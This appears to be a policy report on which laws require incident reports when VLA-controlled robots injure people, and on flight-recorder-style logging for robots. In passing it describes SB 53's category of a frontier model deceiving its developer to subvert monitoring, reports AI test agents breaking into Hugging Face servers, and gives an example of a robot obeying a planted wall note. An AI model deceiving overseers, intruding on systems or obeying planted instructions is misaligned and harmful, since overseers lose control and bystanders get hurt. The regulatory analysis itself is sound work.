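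Both records serve only to show that a machine complies with Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Other robot makers can't ask for them, and an injured person would have to use product liability law to obtain evidence.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer must tell the authorities immediately if it has reason to believe that a machine does not comply with the rules and presents a risk. It does not have to report every accident. As with the American duty to report dangerous consumer products, the company has to judge its own product first.

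The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires member states to send the Commission information on accidents and serious "close calls" for certain categories of machine. The first reports were due in July 2025, and the next are due five years later. The Commission uses this information to decide which categories need stricter assessment before sale. That is a sensible use of near-miss data, but reporting every five years is far too slow to warn anyone about a faulty update.

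### Whether a VLA is a safety component

The future incident-reporting duty for machinery will cover only high-risk AI. According to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system must meet two conditions. The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale.

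The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property (a safety function) and components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The European Union added an exclusion for AI used solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance, where these are unrelated to safety, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

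A robot maker could argue that its VLA falls outside this definition because the model's purpose is to clear tables, which is automation and convenience, and a separate controller handles safety. The amendment's introductory text supports this argument by stating that the provider determines a system's purpose, and that AI does not perform a safety function merely because it operates inside a regulated product.

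The opposite reading is stronger. A VLA that swings a hot pan into someone's hand has endangered that person by malfunctioning, whatever the maker intended it for. The exception for dangerous failures begins with "notwithstanding", so it overrides the exclusion for convenience and automation. The introductory text mostly explains the safety-function part of the definition and can't remove the other part.

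Only Article 6(1) and a few other articles of the AI Act now apply to machinery. The exclusion and its exception are in new paragraphs, 6(1a) and 6(1b), so a lawyer could argue that neither applies to machines. Even if the argument succeeded, little would change, because the definition itself covers components whose failure endangers people.

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly than the AI Act does. It includes only parts that companies sell separately and that the machine does not need in order to work. A robot can't clear a table without its VLA, so the VLA would not qualify. This should not affect the AI Act's test. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports the Commission's view that the Act's definition stands on its own. The Commission took that view in draft guidelines it published on May 19,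 2026, according to the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026), so the view predates the amended wording.

### Whether a fixed VLA is "self-evolving"

Even if a VLA is a safety component, it must also meet the condition about third-party assessment. Most machines don't need third-party assessment, but Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation* lists two new categories that always do: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. These are the relevant categories for most robots that run on a VLA.

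Many VLAs have fixed parameters once they are on the robot. The maker may send a new version every week, but the model doesn't learn between updates, so on a literal reading it is not self-evolving. Its movements may still vary from run to run, even though the relationship between inputs and movements stays the same until the next update.

In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, Intertek (2025) prefers a broader reading based on what a system can do. It acknowledges that most machine-learning models stop learning after deployment, but concludes that even pre-trained models may fall under the term if they show adaptive behaviour during operation. A VLA that works out a new way to grasp an unfamiliar pan would seem to fit.

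The literal reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", and Intertek sells the kind of assessment that a broad reading would make compulsory. But the literal reading would, oddly, require an independent assessment for a VLA that learns slightly from each day's work and not for a fixed one that is just as unpredictable in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some designs fall between fixed and learning systems, such as a fixed model that stores memories of earlier tasks, or a fleet whose recordings automatically feed into the next update.

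Under both readings, the rule applies only if the learned system ensures a safety function, so whether it applies could depend on how the maker divides work between the VLA and the safety controller.

| Robot design | If only learning during use counts as self-evolving | If adaptive pre-trained models also count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed VLA; conventional controller performs every safety function | No compulsory assessment | Probably no compulsory assessment |
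| Fixed VLA also has the job of keeping hot objects away from people | No compulsory assessment | Compulsory assessment |
| VLA keeps learning during use and has that job | Compulsory assessment | Compulsory assessment |

The top row probably describes many of the robots that companies will want to sell. The design is good in most respects, but a conventional controller that limits force can't detect that a pan is hot. If the VLA caused such a robot to burn someone badly, the robot would probably not have needed third-party assessment, its AI would not be high-risk, and the new incident duty would not apply.

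The rules could also discourage makers from being candid about what a VLA does. A maker may face an independent assessment, an extra year-long log and a duty to report incidents if its documentation says that the VLA helps to keep people safe. It may avoid all three by describing the same VLA as a convenience. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating in its final guidelines that a model which directly controls a robot's movements near people is a safety component, and by clarifying what "self-evolving" means. However, guidelines can't remove the link to third-party assessment, because it is part of the Act itself.

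### Accident reports for home robots

The Machinery Regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage electrical goods or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance. A humanoid that cooks, cleans and carries laundry might be one too, but its maker could argue that it is a general-purpose machine.

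If the robot is an appliance with wifi, the law on radio equipment applies. That law remains in Section A of the AI Act's list, so in theory Article 73 could cover the robot directly from August 2028. It probably won't, because makers of radio equipment can generally assess ordinary physical safety themselves, and the European Union specified in July that a third-party assessment required only for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not make AI high-risk.

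The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, already requires manufacturers of consumer products to report accidents in which their products cause death or serious effects on someone's health and safety, whether permanent or temporary. Manufacturers report through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway, to the authorities of the country where the accident happened. Importers and distributors who learn of an accident must tell the manufacturer. These duties also apply to consumer products that have their own safety law, so they should cover a home robot whether or not it counts as machinery.

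The manufacturer must report the accident "without undue delay" once it knows about it, but the rules set no fixed number of days. It must give the product's type and identification number and, if it knows them, the circumstances of the accident. It must also provide more information if the authorities ask. It does not have to name the version of the AI model, and neither do the American forms for workplaces and consumer products require this.

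In the hot pan case, this duty is more useful than Article 73 in one respect, because the maker must report a serious burn caused by the robot without having to decide whether the VLA, the gripper or the safety controller was responsible. It is also more direct than the American rule for consumer products, since a serious injury is enough to require a report. But near misses still go unreported unless the maker concludes that the robot is dangerous.

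### Cybersecurity reports

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, sets the fastest reporting duty. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty also covers products that were already on the market. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 11, 2027.

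After becoming aware of the problem, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The manufacturer submits the reports through a single platform to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

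This law can require a report even when nobody is hurt. If an intruder took over the remote-control link to a home robot and moved its arms in an empty room, the maker would have to report it within a day. If the VLA made the same movements because of a bad update, the law would not apply, because nobody had attacked the robot. European authorities will therefore learn about a hacked robot much sooner than about a badly trained one, even if the two are equally dangerous.

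Some incidents could be classed as either an exploited vulnerability or an accidental misreading of the robot's surroundings. For example, a VLA might read a printed note on a wall as an instruction and make the robot throw a pan. The classification would depend partly on the intent of whoever wrote the note, which the maker may not know within 24 hours. The draft guidance on Article 73 acknowledges that the two laws may overlap and leaves the details for later.

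### Which duty applies when

Medical robots have had the most complete coverage throughout. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious threats to public health. Serious incidents include those that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, so the rule covers dangerous near misses, as the FDA's malfunction trigger does. Article 73 of the AI Act will add little for these robots because it limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, for example if a device worked much less well for patients of one ethnic group.

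EU product law has its weakest reporting rules for factory robots. No EU law yet requires the maker of a factory robot to report every serious injury it causes. If a robot injures a worker, the employer may have to report the accident under national workplace rules, which differ between countries.

| Period | Factory robot | Home robot | Medical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 13, 2024 to September 10, 2026 | National workplace accident reports by the employer | Accident reports by the manufacturer | Medical device incident reports, including some near misses |
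| September 11, 2026 to January 19, 2027 | As before, plus cybersecurity reports | As before, plus cybersecurity reports | No change; the Cyber Resilience Act exempts medical devices |
| January 20, 2027 to August 1, 2028 | As before, plus Machinery Regulation logs and notices of dangerous machines | As before; the machinery rules also apply if the robot is not a household appliance | No change |
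| From August 2, 2028 | As before, plus the machinery version of Article 73 if the AI is high-risk | As before, plus Article 73 or its machinery version if the AI is high-risk, which is doubtful for most designs | As before, plus AI Act logs and reports of fundamental-rights breaches if the AI is high-risk |

A robot can also be high-risk because of how it is used. The AI Act's list of sensitive purposes includes monitoring and evaluating workers, so a warehouse robot that also rated workers could fall directly under Article 73 from December 2, 2027. Some companies may combine warehouse work and worker evaluation in one robot.

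Prototypes may fall outside even the ordinary machinery rules, because the Machinery Regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Research institutions have bought many of the humanoids sold so far, so this exclusion could cover a noticeable share of early accidents. Workplace rules would still protect the people in the laboratory.

Some products will stay exempt after the 2028 date. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company sells one unit of a medical robot in July 2028, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. The Commission has yet to decide whether machinery will get a similar exemption. If it does, a robot that gets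 a new VLA but keeps the same motors, joints and cameras will stay exempt only if the new VLA doesn't count as a significant design change.

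## Incident laws for AI models and whether they reach robots

Most of the reporting duties described so far fall on companies that make, sell or use a machine. California, New York, Illinois and the EU also have laws that require the companies that train the largest AI models to report incidents. Such a law could in principle cover the firm that knows most about why a robot swung a hot pan. But most VLAs are far too small to be covered, and legislators wrote the American laws with catastrophes in mind.

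### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of four events:

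- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its numerical parameters), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

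A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

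A robot accident would almost never meet that test. Even if a faulty update made 60 robots burn 60 people, the developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents. Hitting someone through a clumsy movement is also not assault.

The third event, loss of control, is the realistic one for robots, but the law doesn't define it. On a broad reading, a model is out of control whenever it moves a robot in a way that nobody wanted and nobody could stop in time. Even a blister would then require a report, because the law's threshold is bodily injury, which is far lower than OSHA's threshold of hospital admission. On a narrow reading, the model has to escape or resist human control. The wording allows both readings, but the narrow one fits the rest of the law better, because the legislature's findings list loss of control next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

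An incident in 2026 showed that the threshold for reporting is high. AI agents that OpenAI was testing (about 700, according to Mission Local) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the hack would have been reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A burn from a robot involves bodily injury, which a break-in to a server normally lacks, but it looks much less like a loss of control.

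### Deadlines, recipients and what is in force

A frontier developer in California must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public, such as the person with the burned hand, can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

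The reporting form requires four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require the model's name or version, or the product it was running in. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary once a year, starting in 2027. A robot maker that uses the same model as the one in a reported incident would probably learn nothing useful from the summary.

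New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition, size threshold and four items almost word for word. The main difference is a shorter deadline. A developer must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The office had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)).

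The EU's duty is broader. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

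A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details for companies that sign it. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The first report can be brief, but the company must later analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

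| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| One person badly burned by a robot that a covered model controls | Only if it counts as loss of control | Only if it counts as loss of control | Yes, if the model led to the burn |

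The state laws may not last in their present form. A federal executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The law firm DWT thinks California's and New York's laws could be prime targets (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both states would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead, but no such standard existed when the law firm Davis Polk compared the two laws in spring 2026.

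### Why most VLAs are too small

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a model of this kind with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut text, images and other data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

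Take a model with 7 billion parameters, the approximate size of OpenVLA, and a generous 15 trillion tokens of training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³

That is about 1/160 of the American threshold and 1/16 of the European one. Fine-tuning counts towards the total in California and New York, but fine-tuning on a trillion tokens of robot data would add only 4.2 × 10²² operations, or about 7%. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶ operations.

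Developers are unlikely to build a VLA that large soon, because a VLA has to produce movements quickly and even the much smaller OpenVLA is slow at that.

Training compute is a reasonable but rough guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it is poor at predicting whether a robot will burn somebody, which depends more on the strength of the arm, what it is carrying and who is nearby. California's legislators chose the compute threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies, and acknowledged that smaller models might need further legislation later. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year to keep the law aimed at models "at the frontier", so a review is more likely to raise the threshold than to extend the law to VLAs. For now, the law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller foundation models.

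In the EU, a small VLA may not count as a general-purpose model. Under the rough test in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, images or video. The example above exceeds the compute threshold, but a VLA that can output only movements would not meet the second condition. A VLA that can still hold a conversation might qualify. The Commission could then designate it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are great enough, even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

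### When a frontier model does the planning

Some robots divide the work between two models. A large model on a remote server uses the camera images and the request to break the task into steps, such as "pick up the pan" and "carry it to the sink". A small VLA on the robot then turns each step into movements. The server can run a much larger model because it plans once every few seconds or minutes rather than fifty times a second.

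If training that planner took more than 10²⁶ operations, the American laws cover its developer but not the robot maker. As DWT explains, companies that only use, license or build on other developers' models, including over a network, are not frontier developers.

Suppose a robot follows its planner's instruction to carry a hot pan past a seated guest, and the guest is badly burned. In the EU, the developer would have to report this if the plan led to the burn. In California, it would have to report only if a bad plan counts as loss of control, which is doubtful when the model roughly followed its instructions. If the plan was sensible and the VLA swung too wide, the frontier model may not have contributed. Telling these cases apart requires the planner's output, the VLA's action chunks and the joint readings, and two or three different companies may hold these records.

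Fine-tuning makes it less clear whom the law covers. If a robot maker adapts an openly available frontier model, the result is arguably still a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training counts towards the model's total. But California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used, and the robot maker has added only a little. The original developer could argue that the adapted copy is no longer one of "its" models.

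### What each company can't see

When the planner belongs to another company, the robot maker knows about the injury but can't see how the model was trained, and it usually can't find out whether other customers have had the same problem. The model developer can't see the robot or the guest, and a robot's request may look like any other set of images followed by a list of steps. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it doesn't start if nobody tells the developer.

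New York's governor recognised part of this problem when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act. Her memo, reproduced in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge if an unaffiliated company had modified the model. The reporting section of the final law has no such clause. The clause wouldn't have closed the gap, because it would have excused the developer's ignorance without requiring the robot maker to correct it.

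A contract could do much more. The robot maker could promise to notify the developer within a day of any serious injury or dangerous near miss, and to send the identifiers of the requests the robot made around that time. The developer could promise to preserve those requests and the model's answers, name the exact model version, and warn other customers if the fault lies in the model. Identifiers would let the two firms match their logs without the robot maker having to send images of someone's home in its first message. A small robot maker may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and a developer that also builds robots may be a competitor.

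Legislators could make some of this compulsory. The FDA's rule is a useful precedent because it requires hospitals to tell the manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must already give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, with an exception for some open models. Developers that sign the code of practice also agree to tell those companies and users how to report serious incidents to the developer. The written agreements that Article 25 requires for high-risk systems would also help if the Commission extended them to machinery.

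Unusually, New York's law authorises its new office to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore ask frontier developers for the model version and the product involved without a new law, but it couldn't easily extend the duty to robot makers that have never trained a frontier model.

### The OECD's common form

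In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. It is a voluntary template with 29 criteria, meant to make descriptions of AI incidents consistent across countries and databases. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to harm, which would include a robot moving a pan close to someone's face.

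Several criteria would help a reader recognise a robot. The free-text description is the most obvious, and the name and version of the AI system could identify the model. The type of harm (physical injury), the industry, the system's task and its degree of autonomy would narrow the search further. However, an automated car or a faulty insulin pump can also injure people with little human involvement, so someone would have to read the descriptions to find all the robots, much as Layne did with American workplace deaths.

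The template would be much more useful for robots if it had fields for the type of machine, whether a person was teleoperating it, and the name and version of each of the planner, the VLA and the safety controller. If there is only one field for "the AI system", reporters may enter just the robot's brand name.

### Which regulator should get the report

The best argument for sending robot incidents to an AI body is that one model can run in many kinds of machine. If the same planner causes a burn in a restaurant, a fall in a home and a crushed finger in a warehouse, OSHA may hear about one, the CPSC may hear about another, and the third may go unreported. An AI body could connect them and ask the developer what had changed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues make the related argument in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents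 reaches the government.

For most accidents, the case for leaving reports with product and workplace regulators is stronger. Many of the known accidents and malfunctions involved maintenance work or broken parts. An inspector who understands guards, brakes and emergency stops can deal with those, and product regulators can seek recalls. California's reports go to an emergency management office and New York's will go to a financial regulator, neither of which inspects machines. The person filing usually doesn't know yet whether the model was to blame, so a rule that sends only "AI incidents" to the AI body would depend on a finding that the investigation hasn't made yet.

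Sending full reports to both a product regulator and an AI body would create the kind of duplicates that NHTSA recently eliminated. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats a reporting system's policy goal as one of seven design choices, and the two bodies have different goals. A product regulator needs to decide whether to stop a machine from being used, while an AI body mainly needs to know which model was running and whether similar events have happened elsewhere.

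It would make sense to file one report with the product or workplace regulator and automatically copy a short extract to an AI body whenever a foundation model was planning or controlling the robot's movement, whatever the suspected cause. California and New York can already pass the reports they receive to other agencies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. But reports of robot injuries would mostly have to go the other way, from OSHA or the CPSC to the AI body, and neither agency requires reports to name the model.

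## Two proposals for what to record

The laws described so far mostly set out when a company has to report an accident, and few specify what data the machine must save. Two research groups have proposed what it should save. British roboticists designed a flight recorder for robots and staged accidents to test it. Researchers at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out what investigators would need after an incident with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, usually on a computer. Neither group had VLAs in mind, and each proposal leaves out things that matter for them.

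### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They named it the ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to do without one. They also wanted the law to require it, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*

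In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact directly with people. The recorder can be a software module on the robot, a separate program connected over a network, or part of a hardware unit. It collects data from the sensors, the motors and the software that makes the robot's decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

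| Type of record | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | One | Robot's name, manufacturer and a responsible person; optionally its version, serial number and operator |
| "Data data" | One | Number of robot data records in the store, with the dates and times of the oldest and newest |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Time; optionally motor demands and positions, sensor readings, sound, camera stills, commands, replies, decisions, battery level and wifi status |

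For each motor, the draft has one field for the position the controller demanded and another for the position the motor reached. In the hot pan case, comparing them could distinguish two of the possible causes. Investigators would look at the joint if the demanded positions were sensible and the arm overshot them, and at the software if the demanded positions themselves led into the person's hand.

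However, nearly all the robot data fields are optional, so on a strict reading, a maker could comply with a recorder that saved only the time, every two seconds.

The draft suggests saving motor positions and short-range sensor readings once every two seconds, camera images once every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever someone gives them. That may be enough for the small wheeled robots in its examples, but it is far too slow for a VLA. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a VLA running on a real arm at 30 steps a second, with a new action chunk every 50 steps. At the suggested rates, a black box would save motor positions for one step in 60 and a camera image for at most one in 300. The robot could start and finish a chunk between two motor records, so the pan might be above the table in one record and above the sink in the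 next, with no record of the swing between them.

Each record also has a checksum, a short code computed from its contents and used to detect accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which offers little protection against deliberate changes because anyone who altered a record, including a company with something to hide, could compute a new checksum to match.

### How long the data last

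When the black box is full, each new record replaces the oldest one. Aircraft recorders work the same way but have much more room. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that an aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. Modern aircraft recorders also save more than 1,000 different measurements.

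A car's recorder keeps data from around the time of a triggering event, such as an air bag deployment. A UN working party has proposed both an event data recorder and a separate data storage system for automated vehicles (*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, 2024).

A thirty-second recording would show the swing of the pan, but not somebody knocking the camera that morning. A full day of recording would include the knock, but it would also keep a day of images from inside someone's home. A crash sensor would also be a poor trigger, because the light touch of a hot pan would not set it off.

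A black box that records continuously doesn't need a trigger to start, but something has to stop it from overwriting the data from an accident. The draft standard includes no such step. Its example store holds 400 records, which is about 13 minutes of motor data at the suggested rate. If the robot went back to clearing the table after the accident, it could overwrite the accident data within that time.

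### Interviews and the case of Rose

Winfield and colleagues treat the log as one source of evidence among several. In their proposed process, investigators inspect the scene, interview witnesses and extract the log. They then establish the facts, work out the causes and recommend changes.

To find the causes, the investigators use why-because analysis, which links events in a graph. For each link, they ask whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. If it would, the earlier event was not a necessary cause. The graph can also include "unevents", which are things that should have happened but didn't.

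An invented accident illustrates the process. Rose, an elderly woman with an assistance robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot should call for help but doesn't, and a neighbour finds her. The robot's log for the previous 24 hours shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links it to the home's sensors, that its own sensors were producing bad data, and that it never registered the fall. It had asked for help with the connection, but only by speaking aloud in the flat.

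The log doesn't show why the sensors were failing. In an interview, the cleaner describes wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week, which is the likely cause. Witness statements also show that Rose had not put on her fall-alarm bracelet, but the graph shows that it would not have helped, because its signal went through the same hub. The investigators conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm, and their first recommendation is a backup connection.

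The authors invented both the evidence and the answer, so the story illustrates the method but doesn't test it. It is still a good argument for interviews, because no plausible recorder would have a field for disinfectant.

The investigation team would include independent experts on accidents, human-robot interaction, and robot hardware and software, as well as a senior manager from the site and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The team probably needs the engineer, because only the manufacturer may be able to interpret the log, but both the engineer and the manager work for organisations that could be liable. In aviation, investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, which makes it easier for people to be frank. There is no equivalent rule for robots, and the authors could not name an organisation responsible for investigating accidents with social robots.

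### Staged accidents

The same researchers later tested the black box in mock accidents, with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators. RoboTIPS (2025), their project's website, describes one in July 2022 with Pepper, a humanoid care robot, and another in June 2023 with a toy robot dog whose behaviour a virus had changed. In both cases the investigators worked out what the robot had done.

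*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports a third exercise in more detail. "Paul", a warehouse worker, wears a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and accuses Paul of using the suit to push him. Paul later carries on alone, against advice, and a box falls on his face. The suit's black box recorded 12 values once a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow and signals from sensors on the arm muscles.

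The investigators could not tell from the log whether Paul had pushed Mike. It showed no arm movement at the time, which was evidence that he had not, but a genuine fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle signals. The investigators therefore had low confidence in their conclusion. The recorder may also have sampled too slowly to catch a shove, which can take less than a second.

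The investigators were highly confident about the falling box. All the logged values had dropped to zero, so they concluded that the suit had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had cut the power on purpose. The authors call this evidence unambiguous, but they also recommend adding a "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is on and working, because a row of zeros could instead mean that the recorder had failed.

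The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot or replay them. They also wished they had looked at the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

The exoskeleton team had no expert on exoskeletons, so its success suggests that investigators can get useful evidence from a log without specialist knowledge of the robot. The exercises are weaker evidence of how much the log adds, because the researchers don't describe a comparison group that worked without it.

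### What a VLA would leave in the black box

The draft standard has a field for the robot's decision, with a numerical code and an optional reason. In the example record, a wheeled robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". This format works for a robot whose software chooses from a list of actions for reasons that a programmer wrote down.

A VLA doesn't choose from such a list, and its computation may not contain a reason that people can read. The maker could record its decision as "clearing the table" throughout the accident, which would be accurate but wouldn't help explain what happened.

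The draft also lacks dedicated fields for the model version, the action chunk, the force at the gripper and whether a remote operator was in control. Makers could record all of these in the fields the draft leaves for them to define, but each would then use its own format, and investigators would lose much of the benefit of a common standard. Because the black box holds only one metadata record, it has no obvious place for a history of versions. If the robot installed an update on the night after the burn and rewrote that record, investigators would find the new version instead of the one that was running when the robot swung the pan.

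Other roboticists have built or described recorders that address some of these problems. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) presents a black box that engineers can adapt to different robots by editing a configuration file. In one project, the robot's data go to a central server whenever it returns to its charging station, which would protect them from later overwriting. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for recording sensor data, ideally without loss, along with the controller's changing state, and for software to scroll through a run afterwards. This is close to the tool the exoskeleton investigators asked for.

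Researchers also keep much better records of their own experiments than the draft standard requires. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, saves all of each run's random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Its demonstration recorder stores what the robot observed before and after each action, the command it carried out, the camera timestamps and the control frequency. But formats still differ between laboratories. *RoboLineage* (2026) says the field would benefit from simple common standards for records of robot runs and for information about the models.

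### Three kinds of cause for AI agents

The black box is least suited to investigating a model whose decisions nobody programmed, and software agents raise the same problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups.

*System factors* come from development and stay the same wherever the agent is used: training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the ordinary code around the model. *Contextual factors* are specific to one occasion, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or misleading information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in the agent's behaviour. The authors sort these into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and stress that the labels do not imply a human-like mind.

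In the hot pan example, the new recordings of people briskly clearing cold plates would be a system factor, and the request that didn't mention the heat would be a contextual factor. The cognitive error could be failing to detect the hand, failing to recognise that the pan was hot, choosing a route too close to the person, or carrying out a good plan badly. The groups are useful because they suggest different remedies. The developer can change the training data, and the maker can have the robot ask about hot objects before it starts.

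Investigators need three sources of information to find out which factors contributed to an incident. For each source, Ezell and colleagues separate what the incident report should include from what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Source | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
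| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, settings such as random seeds | Training and test details, a log of changes for each version and, in serious cases, secure access to the model |
| Tools | What each tool is, its version and what it lets the agent do | What the agent did with it, its state before, during and after, and any errors |

This division addresses a tension that most of the legal forms do not. A report needs the model version to be specific enough to act on, but including every camera image from someone's kitchen would make it too intrusive to circulate. Under this scheme, a robot maker would send the version immediately and keep the images in secure storage. The random seed is a small item, but it matters a great deal for many VLAs because it would let investigators recreate the noise that an action chunk started from.

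One proposal is for developers to keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period if an investigation needs them, and keep logs longer for riskier uses. It cites Anthropic's default of 30 days, as of 2025. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. If a robot's planner ran under such an agreement, evidence from the planner might be gone before anyone asked for it.

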